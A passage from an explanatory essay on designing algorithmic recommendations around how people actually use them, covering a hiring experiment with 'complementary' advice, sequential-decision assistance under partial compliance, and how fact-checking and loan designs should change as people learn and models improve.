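- **Change**: either recommendation makes her switch from the decision she would have made without one.

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation to hire never turns a hire into a rejection, and that a recommendation to reject never turns a rejection into a hire. This rules out the last two types. The designer should then choose each recommendation for the cases where the manager will comply, since it doesn't change the decision in the other cases.

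The most accurate recommendation may therefore be poor advice. In their online experiment, 1,083 participants each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who used only the role, or only the personality type, could be right 76% of the time.

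Type E applicants were mostly good, but only because of the engineers among them. An algorithm deciding alone should hire type E. But people who know that every engineer is good will hire the engineers anyway, so the advice matters mainly for the other type E applicants, who were mostly bad. A "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended rejecting type E. Two other algorithms gave no recommendation for types B and C, where an applicant's role was more informative.

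| Algorithm | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best when deciding alone | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Best when deciding alone, with some silence | 78.8% |
| Complementary, with some silence | 80.1% |

With the complementary algorithm, people did better than either could have done alone. An ideal person would have done best with the last algorithm, making only one mistake in 25. Real participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary one, because withholding advice helps only if people then use their own evidence well, and the participants' decisions without advice were erratic.

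The experiment suited this approach because the designers knew exactly what participants knew, and participants could see how the algorithm worked. Even then, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clearer among those who got every question right. A company would rarely know what its managers know, and it couldn't tell from records of their unaided decisions when they would follow advice.

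Partial compliance can do more damage when one decision leads to another. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example in which going left earns 0.5 points and going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. Without advice, a novice goes left at the start, but she would choose at random if she reached the second choice. The best plan is to go right twice. If she follows each suggestion with probability α, suggesting that plan earns her (1 − α)/2 + α² points on average. At α = 0.3 this is 0.44, less than the 0.5 she earns without advice, because she may follow the first suggestion and ignore the second. Suggesting the plan helps her only when α is above one half.

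Their assistant estimates from a user's choices how likely she is to accept advice, and adjusts its suggestions as it learns. In simulations, it did the most harm when it greatly overestimated how likely she was to accept. They haven't yet tested it with people.

### Improving people's decisions or designing around them

An institution could instead try to bring people closer to the ideal policy. If it succeeded, most of the design problem would disappear, because showing exact figures would be best and people would never do worse than the model alone. Automation could still save effort.

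How much this could add depends on the task. Perfect use of the evidence would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by an estimated 2.2 points, while the best division of cases already raised it by 2.6. The loan specialists could have gained 12 points over their results with the exact score, but seeing bands gained them only 4. In the hiring experiment, the best design reached 82%, while an ideal person could have reached 96%.

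Training also has to address the right mistake. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own evidence would have added 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the model would have added only 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem, so teaching people to trust the model more might help them but do almost nothing for the fact-checkers. None of these experiments tested training. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue against relying on it because most earlier research found that training in judgment works only if it is extensive, and that the benefits rarely carry over to other kinds of task.

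An institution can design around people's mistakes now and measure the result, without knowing why they make them. It can even build the model for this purpose, as Bansal and colleagues tried to do by training one on the team's score. But a fixed design can become wrong as people learn.

Suppose the loan officer learns to weigh evidence correctly and gains information, unavailable to the model, that puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 10%. With an exact score of 95%, she would estimate a 68% chance and approve the loan. If she still sees only "above 50%", she would estimate 31% and refuse. The complementary hiring algorithm has a similar problem, because it depends on managers overriding it for engineers. A manager who came to trust it completely would reject good engineers of type E. A designer could also exaggerate the model's figures to offset people's tendency to discount them,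 but Agarwal and colleagues warn that this may stop working once people notice that the figures aren't calibrated.

A new model also changes the best design. If V stays the same, the designer can update the design just by finding out how often the new model gives each probability. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The true figure may be higher, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors they checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. With the new model, the share of cases that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the best design's gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. An institution that let people make every decision, and showed them the model's exact figures, would be slightly more accurate than the old model but 3.4 points less accurate than the new one.

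Nobody has tested these predictions with people, and even the estimated remaining gain of 0.4 points may be too high. The new model can search the web, as the fact-checkers could, so the statements on which its confidence is still low may also be hard for people. V(0.5) would then be lower than the 0.62 measured with the old model.

An institution therefore needs to keep measuring V, including on the cases it automates. If it sends people no cases above 0.69, it can't discover that they have improved at them. It could send them a small random share of these cases with the exact figures. On a statement at 81%, with β = 1, each check would lower accuracy by an average of 0.04 points and take some of the person's effort.
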